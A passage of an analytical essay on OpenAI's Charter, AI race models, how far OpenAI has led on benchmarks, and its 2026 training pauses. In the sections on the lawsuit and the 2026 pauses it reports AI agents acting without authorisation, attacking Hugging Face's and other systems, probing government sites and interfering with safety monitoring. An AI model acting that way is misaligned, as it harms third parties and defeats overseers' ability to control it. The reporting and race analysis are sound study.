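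Altman confronted Toner about the paper, saying it had harmed the company. In an email to colleagues, he wrote that he had reprimanded her for putting OpenAI at risk while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating it, according to a New York Times report that Futurism summarised. He objected to a director criticising the company in public at a bad moment. In the reported exchanges, he did not dispute that ChatGPT had led other companies to cut corners. Toner told the board that she had been writing for an academic audience and wished she had phrased some things better.

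Altman then tried to have Toner removed. She later said that he "started lying to other board members" to push her out (Fortune, 2024). A person familiar with Altman's view told the New Yorker that he admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate anyone. The episode added to some directors' distrust of him, and four of them dismissed him on 17 November 2023.

Toner has denied that the board fired Altman to enforce the Charter's warning about racing. When she left the board, she wrote that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", according to Robison (2023). The directors said they could no longer believe what Altman told them.

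### What would have happened anyway

Defenders of OpenAI reply that the race was coming with or without it, and a good deal of evidence from the years just before ChatGPT supports them. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion adjustable values. By April 2022 Microsoft and Nvidia had built a language model about three times as large, Google had built another of roughly the same size, and DeepMind had one with 280 billion. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had announced a model with 1.75 trillion, though its different design makes direct comparison misleading. The Chinese hedge fund that later created DeepSeek had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips before ChatGPT existed. With so many developers so far along, and Claude already working, somebody would probably have released a very capable chatbot in 2023.

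All these models came after GPT-3, however. OpenAI had also published research in 2020 showing that language models improve predictably as they get bigger, which told competitors what to expect in return for their money. The answer therefore depends on how much of OpenAI's history one imagines away:

- **Without the ChatGPT launch of November 2022.** Other companies had the technology and would have needed only a reason to release it. The delay would probably have been months, or perhaps a year.
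- **Without GPT-3 and OpenAI's published results on scaling.** Google had the transformer and more chips than anyone, but its researchers had not concentrated them on one enormous language model. The delay might have been longer.
- **Without OpenAI at all.** Anthropic would not exist in its present form, nor would Safe Superintelligence, and Google might have faced little competition. Nobody can say with any confidence how fast it would have moved.

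Critics who object to OpenAI's earlier decisions can claim a larger effect on the race, but with weaker evidence. The case against ChatGPT rests on solid facts, though it involves a fairly small delay. If OpenAI had never started, the race might have been delayed by many years, but critics can't show that it would have been.

Competition from China is a weaker defense of OpenAI's bid to lead than its defenders sometimes suggest. Chinese companies plainly compete hard to build good models, but Rendall and colleagues do not yet see a national effort to reach AGI first. A slower American industry would not necessarily have lost to such an effort.

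Another reply is that an early launch was good for safety because it made people aware of the risks. Experts had been warning a small audience about advanced AI for years. ChatGPT let the public try the technology, and within months the subject was in the news every day. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders, including Musk, signed the open letter of March 2023. At the end of May, Altman, Demis Hassabis, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", as Goudarzi (2023) reported. If the labs had kept working in private, the public might have first encountered the technology in a much more powerful form.

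This is the best argument for what OpenAI did. Its main weakness is that ChatGPT's launch also drew investors' attention, and the money and new competitors arrived within months, while laws take years to write. The March letter already described the labs as "locked in an out-of-control race". Losing a year or so could have been worthwhile if public attention eventually leads to rules that every developer must follow, but otherwise the launch mostly gave everyone less time.

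Whether the race has been less safe than the alternative is a separate question, because a developer's speed doesn't determine how careful it is. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

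That sounds very much like the race the Charter warned about, "without time for adequate safety precautions". Not For Private Gain (2026), a review of OpenAI's conduct since its restructuring, gives some supporting details. It reports that the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and that OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. But a lawsuit is one side's account, and haste is not the only possible cause. The same review notes that models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into other organisations' systems. Several labs may have made similar mistakes because they were all under pressure, or because nobody yet knows how to contain such agents reliably.

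### The brake in the Charter

OpenAI anticipated at least part of this problem in 2018 and wrote the stop-and-assist clause to address the danger of a race. If the clause worked, the criticism of the technical leadership clause would be much weaker, because OpenAI would stop competing when competition became most dangerous. But the clause can work only if someone decides that another project is close to AGI, is ahead of OpenAI, and deserves help.

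Judging how close a rival is to success requires a forecast. OpenAI described the typical trigger as a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but did not specify who would decide whether a rival had reached it, or from what evidence. Labs keep their best models secret, so OpenAI would have to guess at a rival's progress, and a rival that expected to win would have little reason to help. OpenAI's forecasts from 2017, when Sutskever thought robotics would be solved within three years, cast doubt on its ability to guess well.

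The rival must also come close to AGI "before we do". Suppose OpenAI gives Anthropic a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and gives itself 70%. Anthropic is past the threshold, but OpenAI can still believe it will get there first and keep competing. If Anthropic has made the same promise and makes the same estimates with the names reversed, neither lab stops competing. The clause therefore has the least effect in a close race, which is what the Charter warned about, and works best when one lab is far ahead and everybody knows it.

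Not For Private Gain cites an interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he was even roughly right, then Google and Anthropic, which are at most months behind, probably have a better-than-even chance of doing the same within two years. On Altman's forecast, at least one competitor would therefore meet the example condition in the Charter, except for the words "before we do".

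Nobody is responsible for deciding when AGI has arrived, either. For a time, OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft required an independent panel of experts to confirm any announcement by OpenAI that it had built AGI, because payments between the companies depended on it. In April 2026 the companies changed the deal so that the payments no longer did. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, Brockman welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" but called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an Axios report quoted by the technology blog Tech Trenches. People can disagree indefinitely about whether a developer is close to AGI in that sense. Tech Trenches also points out that the launch materials did not show how Astra met the Charter's definition.

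In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI asked Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, test the most capable models and watch for AI systems that improve themselves. A government agency with access to every lab's internal work could provide the impartial forecast the clause needs, but OpenAI did not propose using the center for that.

Judging whether a rival is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" is harder still, because OpenAI would be assessing a competitor and would be tempted to find fault with it. A duty in force since October 2025 might counteract that temptation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the directors of the business to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in matters of safety and security. If a decision to stop competing counts as such a matter, they would have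 to disregard investors' losses when making it. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it thinks "safety and security" covers.

Even if OpenAI decided to help a rival, competition law could be an obstacle, because regulators are usually suspicious when one large company agrees to stop competing with another.

### What has happened to the promise

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the stop-and-assist clause. It came closest in the days after the board dismissed Altman, when directors approached Dario Amodei about becoming chief executive and merging OpenAI with Anthropic. He declined. In 2025 testimony for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said that he had opposed the merger, that other directors had been more supportive, and that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles.

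A merger with a safety-minded rival would have done much of what the clause promised, but under different circumstances. Anthropic was not about to build AGI and did not have a better public model than GPT-4. The board needed a new leader quickly, and there is no report that any director cited the clause.

The board showed that it took the Charter's priorities literally. When executives warned Toner that removing Altman could destroy the company, she replied that even destroying it could be consistent with its mission. Most of the staff disagreed and threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. A board that invoked stop-and-assist against the chief executive's wishes would probably face the same revolt, from employees whose shares would lose much of their value. In Toner's terms, the clause was an attempt at "tying hands". That works only if breaking the promise would hurt the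 company more than keeping it, and by 2023 keeping it could have cost OpenAI tens of billions of dollars.

The promise nearly disappeared in the restructuring. In its November 2025 comparison of the plans, Not For Private Gain judged that the December 2024 proposal would have dropped it "by default". The agreement with California kept it by requiring the new company to publish the Charter. But the agreement does not require notice before OpenAI rewrites the Charter, whereas the nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the company's mission.

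Altman left the clause out of the April 2026 principles without saying that he was withdrawing the promise. Perhaps he thinks working with other labs is a more realistic way to cooperate than standing aside for a winner. That would be a reasonable view now that several labs are so closely matched, but he hasn't argued for it in public.

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to stop-and-assist and to describe what it had done to prepare. The group wrote that the clause distinguishes OpenAI's mission from that of an ordinary AI company, but that OpenAI had given little indication of how it now regarded the obligation. It asked for the answers in OpenAI's first annual report on progress towards the mission, which the company was due to publish under its agreement with California. Real preparation would include naming the people who estimate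 how close rivals are, agreeing with those rivals on what information to share, and deciding which staff and computers OpenAI would hand over.

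## How much safety a lead can buy

OpenAI has never stopped competing in order to help a rival, so any extra caution has to come out of its own lead. How much caution the lead allows depends on its size and on what rivals do when OpenAI slows down. Several formal models and one experiment deal with rivals' behaviour, and public test scores give a rough measure of OpenAI's lead.

### The price of safety in a race

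*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams racing to build the first AI. Later work on AI races often starts from this model. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

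Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. With e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to companies, gives two reasons why a firm might prefer a rival's win to a disaster: being first may not be worth much, or a disaster may threaten the wider economy.

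Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − D. Its AI then works with a probability of about s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The follower therefore gains by cutting corners when

s − D > (1 − e)s, or more simply, s > D/e.

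The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = min(1, D/e). Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula for any number of teams, with D as the gap between the top two. It gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Lead (D) | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Halving the follower's enmity allows the leader as much extra safety as doubling its lead. The leader's own concern for safety does not appear in the formula, because every team in the model prefers a safe success and takes risks only to avoid losing. A leader that chooses more safety than the formula allows makes disaster more likely. With a lead of D = 0.3 and enmity of e = 1, the formula allows a safety level of s = 0.3. If the leader chooses 0.5 instead, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.2, and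 the chance of disaster rises from 70% to about 80%.

That result supports OpenAI's worry about losing to someone less careful. But the model gives much less support to the technical leadership clause, which requires only that OpenAI be "on the cutting edge". When several labs are there together, D is close to zero, and unless enmity is very low, the winner has room for almost no precautions.

### More teams and more information

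To work out the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a limit, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
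|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut its precautions, but it has less reason to if it cannot see the gap. The race is usually safer when each team knows only its own capability than when every team's capability is public, although the order can reverse when enmity and µ are both low. Extra teams nearly always add risk. The exception is a race that depends mainly on skill and in which teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams take risks there, and they are less likely to win when there are more competitors.

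So a safety-minded newcomer starts with a handicap, because it makes the race more dangerous simply by joining. With enmity e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of its only rival has a safety level of 0.3. If a newcomer with the same enmity enters 0.1 behind the leader, that level falls to 0.1. If the newcomer's enmity is only a third, the leader can stay at 0.3, because 0.1 divided by a third is 0.3. A newcomer that would be fairly content to see a careful rival win therefore does no harm from second place, and OpenAI promised to be that kind of competitor in its stop-and-assist clause.

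OpenAI hoped to do more than avoid harm, though. In the model, the newcomer makes the race safer only if it gains a bigger lead than the old leader had or lowers the other teams' enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They do not consider that a newcomer might discover safety methods that everyone adopts, which is a large part of OpenAI's case for being at the frontier.

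### When rivals can respond

The teams in that model choose only once, whereas real labs release several models a year and can watch what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk can grow as capability gets further ahead of safety research.

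Their answer depends on how large the risk is compared with the profit from moving faster. Both firms race when the relative risk is low. When it is high, racing at full speed cannot last, because each firm would do better by slowing down. In between, the two firms could settle into racing or going slower, depending on what each expects the other to do.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm starts slightly ahead of its rival and level with safety research. The leader slows to the speed of safety research while the follower catches up. If the follower then slows too, both stay safe permanently. If the follower is determined to race regardless, the leader has given up its advantage for a short safe period. Its payoff is then 0.3396, only about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start, but a firm that cares only about profit will still choose to race. Fudenberg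 and Koh count only the firms' own losses from a disaster, and they note that restraint becomes easier if firms also care about harm to others.

The leader in this example gives up its lead rather than using the extra time it provides. This is worthwhile only if the rival responds. A lab that promises to pause when it is ahead therefore needs to know a good deal about what its rivals would do next.

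A leader also needs to see what its rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can hide internal progress for a fixed period before releasing it. The longer the period, the further a firm that cheats can get before its rival notices, and at intermediate levels of risk a long enough delay makes mutual restraint impossible. The finding that information is dangerous comes from a model of a race with a single decision, where a team can use what it knows about its rivals only to judge how many precautions to drop. In a long race, a team can also check that its rival is holding back and speed up if it isn't. Frontier labs are in a long race, so secrecy is probably a greater danger for them than information.

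### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the gap between racing and restraint. In the model, three labs go through a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to devote to making models more capable. Faster research improves its odds of winning a commercial prize but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so the labs have more of it at each level of capability if the takeoff is slower.

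| Situation | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs under a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half of their compute on research, and sets the strength of the competition to produce that share. The 69 months is calculated from these assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, and it agrees with the older model about extra competitors.

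Gan also finds that if one lab alone adopts the slow pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that would come from all three labs following the rule.

Few labs could make such a sacrifice, so a smaller one is more informative. Near racing speed, a one-month delay by all three labs lowers the total hazard by about 0.083 in Gan's units, and each lab accounts for a third of that. At this rate, a lab that used up a three-month lead alone would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. If all three labs waited three months, it would fall to about 68%. These figures are rough because the labs in Gan's model pick one speed at the start and never react to who is ahead, but they suggest that a short lead adds little safety if only the leader slows down.

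Gan fixes the share of compute that labs devote to safety at 5%. Raising it to 25% at every lab lowers the risk only to 54%, partly because labs respond to the lower danger by racing harder.

Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab published its findings about capability at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In 2016 Sutskever argued nearly the opposite, that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous build unsafe AI. Gan's result does not answer that worry, because his three labs have the same risks and incentives, and he leaves out foreign rivals who would read the same papers.

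### People in a simulated race

Formal models assume that the players calculate well, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people play. They recruited 471 members of the public online and analysed the results for 338, who played in pairs, each in the role of a company.

In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a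 setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The rules made taking a small risk very attractive. In a nine-round game against someone who always played Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize. When the maximum setback risk was 60%, that choice carried a risk of less than 7%.

Neither of the main predictions the researchers registered in advance held up. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, whose players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

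The more interesting findings come from exploratory analysis and need replication. A player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 1.8 times the odds of doing the same, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. Being ahead had a weaker effect. After both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result only just reached statistical significance and disappeared in one version of the analysis. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, a lead if anything made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely.

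The paper's title is therefore somewhat stronger than the data support. Players responded more reliably to what their rival had just done than to who was in front. If labs behave similarly, visible caution by a leader might do more good than the lead. But a setback in this game hurt only the winner, whereas a catastrophe would hurt everyone, and the behavior of people playing for a few pounds is weak evidence of how executives with billions at stake would behave.

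### How far ahead OpenAI has been

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. No model since has stayed on top for 100 days, and the median time on top has been about seven weeks.

OpenAI had the top-scoring public model for about 86% of the 39 months up to June 2026, according to scores from Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times, which overstates how quickly OpenAI loses its place. By Epoch AI's later scores, the lead passed between companies only nine times, and the other changes were OpenAI replacing its own model. Anthropic and Google overtook OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, usually for a few weeks at a time, though Claude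 3.5 Sonnet led for 12 weeks in the summer of 2024.

Holding first place by launching one model after another is not the same as having time to spare. A better measure of slack is how long OpenAI could have stood still after each release before a rival's public model matched it. Epoch's scores and release dates give these figures:

| OpenAI model | Released | First rival model to match it | Days later |
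|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 38 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 104 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 216 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 126 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 96 |
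| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 |

The typical lead is about three and a half months. Of the models after GPT-4, only o3 would have stayed unmatched for six months, roughly the time that OpenAI spent on GPT-4's safety. Even then, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after 12 weeks, a difference too small to be meaningful on an index whose scores are uncertain by several points. GPT-4's long lead is also uncertain, because Claude 3 Opus passed it by only 0.3 points.

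Delays also set a lab back more than they used to. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared in September 2024. The top score rose by about 6 points a year before then and has risen by about 14 a year since. A three-month delay now puts a lab about 3.5 points behind, up from about 1.5.

### The position in 2026

OpenAI no longer had a clear lead by the summer of 2026. On Epoch AI's index in September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 and its newer GPT-5.6 Sol 161.1. The gap between the first two equals about three weeks of progress and is well within the margin of error. An earlier version of the index ranked those two in the opposite order. In November, Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* described the two companies' newest models as roughly tied on the index.

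A second measure, the Arena leaderboard, puts OpenAI further back. It rates models by which of two answers people prefer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists March ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. On the usual reading of such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's best model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. OpenAI led Epoch's index that same month, so the order of the top labs depends on the measure used.

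METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when the model succeeds at it half the time. In November 2026 it reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours on its newer tasks. At that rate, a lab three months behind has a horizon of about 15 hours, which is 1.8 times shorter. For a lab seven weeks behind, the horizon is about 1.4 times shorter. A short lead can therefore mean a noticeable difference in what a model can do, though it leaves little time for testing.

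However, OpenAI would still be at the frontier if it fell a few months behind. In Epoch's September figures, Google's best public model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was about 4.6 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, or roughly four months of progress. If Google counts as a frontier lab despite that gap, OpenAI could have waited another four months and still met the clause's condition.

Competitors' progress is another reason not to wait too long. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A lab that holds back a dangerous ability for half a year may find that others have already released something similar. It can still use the time to prepare defences, but it cannot count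 on keeping the ability out of circulation.

### What public scores leave out

All these figures describe public models. Labs test their best systems privately for months, so OpenAI's true lead in 2023 may have been longer or shorter than 352 days, depending on what its rivals had in private. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro topped the index while Anthropic had already given Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that those partners were using it to find and fix software flaws before the model's public release. Holding back a model can also lower a lab's place in a ranking of public models, so caution may explain part of an apparent loss of leadership.

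The scores also leave out how quickly each lab is improving. A company with more compute, or with better AI tools for its own researchers, may be further ahead than its latest product suggests. Theft can reduce a lead, and Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage could make any country's advantage short-lived.

A general score also doesn't show who is ahead in the abilities that matter most for safety. Two models with the same score can differ greatly in hacking or biology. A lab that trails on the general score could feel pressure to speed up even though it leads in those areas and has good reason to slow down.

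OpenAI does not know how large its lead is either, because it cannot see Google's or Anthropic's unreleased work. If it believes it is three months ahead and spends all three on precautions, it may discover at launch that it was only one month ahead. A lab that wants to stay in front will therefore tend to spend less time on precautions than its lead would allow. If labs shared information about unreleased models, they would be less uncertain about their leads and could more easily slow down together.

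## Slowing down from the front: withheld models, training pauses and shared limits

OpenAI has slowed down for safety several times. In 2019 and 2022 it held back finished models while it was ahead of its rivals. In 2026, when it had little or no lead, it also stopped some of its training.

### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a version about a twelfth of the full size. It worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

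The staged release lasted nine months, but it limited access to the technology for only about six. In August two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Altman now calls the original worry misplaced. The lack of widespread abuse after the staged release is weak evidence for that, since the caution may have helped prevent it. The copy is better evidence, because anyone could use it and no wave of abuse followed.

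GPT-4 is the clearest case of OpenAI using a lead to gain time for safety work. The model finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI launched it on 14 March 2023. The delay did OpenAI little competitive harm, since no rival's public model matched GPT-4 for almost a year after the launch. But the delay was only partial. Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 into Bing five weeks before the launch, and OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT during the same months, so it was competing with a weaker model while holding back a stronger one.

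### The pauses of 2026

Developers train a large model in two main stages: pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. By 2026 OpenAI's models were capable enough to do damage during training and testing, before any customer could use them. In several incidents that summer, OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions, some of which affected other organisations' systems.

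OpenAI responded with a series of stops that differed in scope:

| When | What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | It restored them case by case |
| Probably late July or early August | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Much of it was still waiting on 18 August |
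| Before 18 August | Its largest planned RL run | No end date given |
| 25 September | Training of its latest models | Until it had "additional safeguards" |
| 28 September (announced) | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A successor came out in November |

This variety explains why sources disagree about when the first pause began. After OpenAI's 18 August post on pacing model development, the technology site tbreak wrote that the company "is pausing" RL training, as if a two-week pause were just starting. The post described the pause in the past tense. If the pause was over by then, it began no later than 4 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, but the company had already stopped some research runs in July, immediately after its agents attacked Hugging Face. So the first pause of any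 kind came in July, and the first known pause in training came some weeks later.

Fortune reported that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the "Critical" level. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that level for Astra. This commitment explains the restrictions on Astra, but if the two-week RL pause had already begun by then, OpenAI seems to have chosen that pause without a rule requiring it.

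Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, did not join in. On 14 August it said its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its own report were followed. Axios noted that the two companies might now release models on different schedules while both prepared to go public.

The slowdown ended for customers on 3 September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first notice about it and 16 days after the post on pacing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI then changed several test results in its launch announcement. Some of the changes made Astra look better and Anthropic's models worse. They may have been honest corrections, but OpenAI was plainly using the comparison with Anthropic to sell Astra within weeks of a safety pause.

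### A second pause and a shelved model

The September pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing some of the summer's incidents. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. This pause seems to have been broader than the August one, because OpenAI did not limit it to RL, and Altman and Brockman later said it had covered testing too.

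Three days later OpenAI said it was holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company had planned to release it in October.

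The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI probably didn't choose that timing, since the Wall Street Journal broke the story.

OpenAI never said when the second pause ended. It was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by 18 November, so customers waited a month or two longer for an improved model. That wait was much shorter than the one for GPT-4, but it is arguably better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI had no comfortable lead in September and the model it shelved was ready to sell.

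Problems continued despite the extra caution. In October OpenAI disclosed two more incidents, in which models helping to repair its systems interfered with safety monitoring, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (*Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势*, 2026).

### Calls to slow down together

OpenAI's staff had asked for a collective slowdown before the company paused anything publicly. The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to help slow every lab at once. Constantin reports that 1,134 lab employees signed it, and Axios' count of more than 1,200 presumably includes later signatures. This form of advocacy depends on working at the frontier, because officials could hardly dismiss the people building the systems as uninformed. But it did not depend on their employers being in the lead, and the signatories came from several companies.

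On 6 September, three days after Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". According to *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026), he wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on responsibly. Pachocki said OpenAI was prepared to hold off on further scaling when necessary, but he announced no immediate slowdown.

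Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, summarises the rest of the argument. Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, within a few years. He thinks OpenAI can hold back by itself for a time but cannot solve the problem alone, and that governments and labs need to enforce common international safety standards. He also thinks researchers can choose which abilities to develop, and that so far they have mostly steered towards self-improvement.

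That last point weakens the premise that somebody will build AGI whatever OpenAI does. If researchers choose the direction of progress, a frontier lab helps decide what its rivals will have to match. It could use its position to develop safer kinds of AI first, which is a better argument for the technical leadership clause than the claim that AGI is inevitable. But by the same reasoning, OpenAI is partly responsible for the direction it has already chosen.

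Altman took up the call for joint action within days. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a staff meeting where Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. In a Fortune interview, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he argued that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, meaning an evidence-based argument that the model does what people intend and that they can monitor and control it. He wanted common standards for developing and testing models, and later that month he made a similar request to the UN Security Council.

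Altman's position on acting alone was less steady. In August he wrote on X that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. In October he told staff that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind while it waited for others to agree. The two remarks are compatible if acting alone means short pauses that do not change who is in front. The October remark is very close to the technical leadership clause, though Altman is not reported to have cited it. 虎嗅网 sums up the logic as having to keep competing for superintelligence today in order to build it safely later.

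At the same meeting he went through three proposals for the final stage of AI development, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*:

- An international agency would inspect the most advanced developers, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites.
- The leading labs would merge, which he called the "Demis" plan, after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.
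- One company would get so far ahead that it could stop everybody else, which he called the "Eliezer" plan, after Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Altman preferred the first plan and opposed the third. A merger comes closest to OpenAI's old stop-and-assist promise, except that nobody would have to decide which lab deserved to win. The third plan would take technical leadership to its extreme and is the only one that requires a commanding lead. If Altman rejects it, he needs OpenAI to be near the front only for bargaining power.

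OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning a standards body for frontier AI, to start in late 2026 or early 2027. They disagreed over whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find it hard to pace AI, and even harder to get every frontier developer to agree on how to do it.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

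Labs cannot agree on a limit without a way to measure what they are limiting. On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability *p* to the one that actually comes next. The score is the average of the negative logarithms over *N* tokens:

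log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

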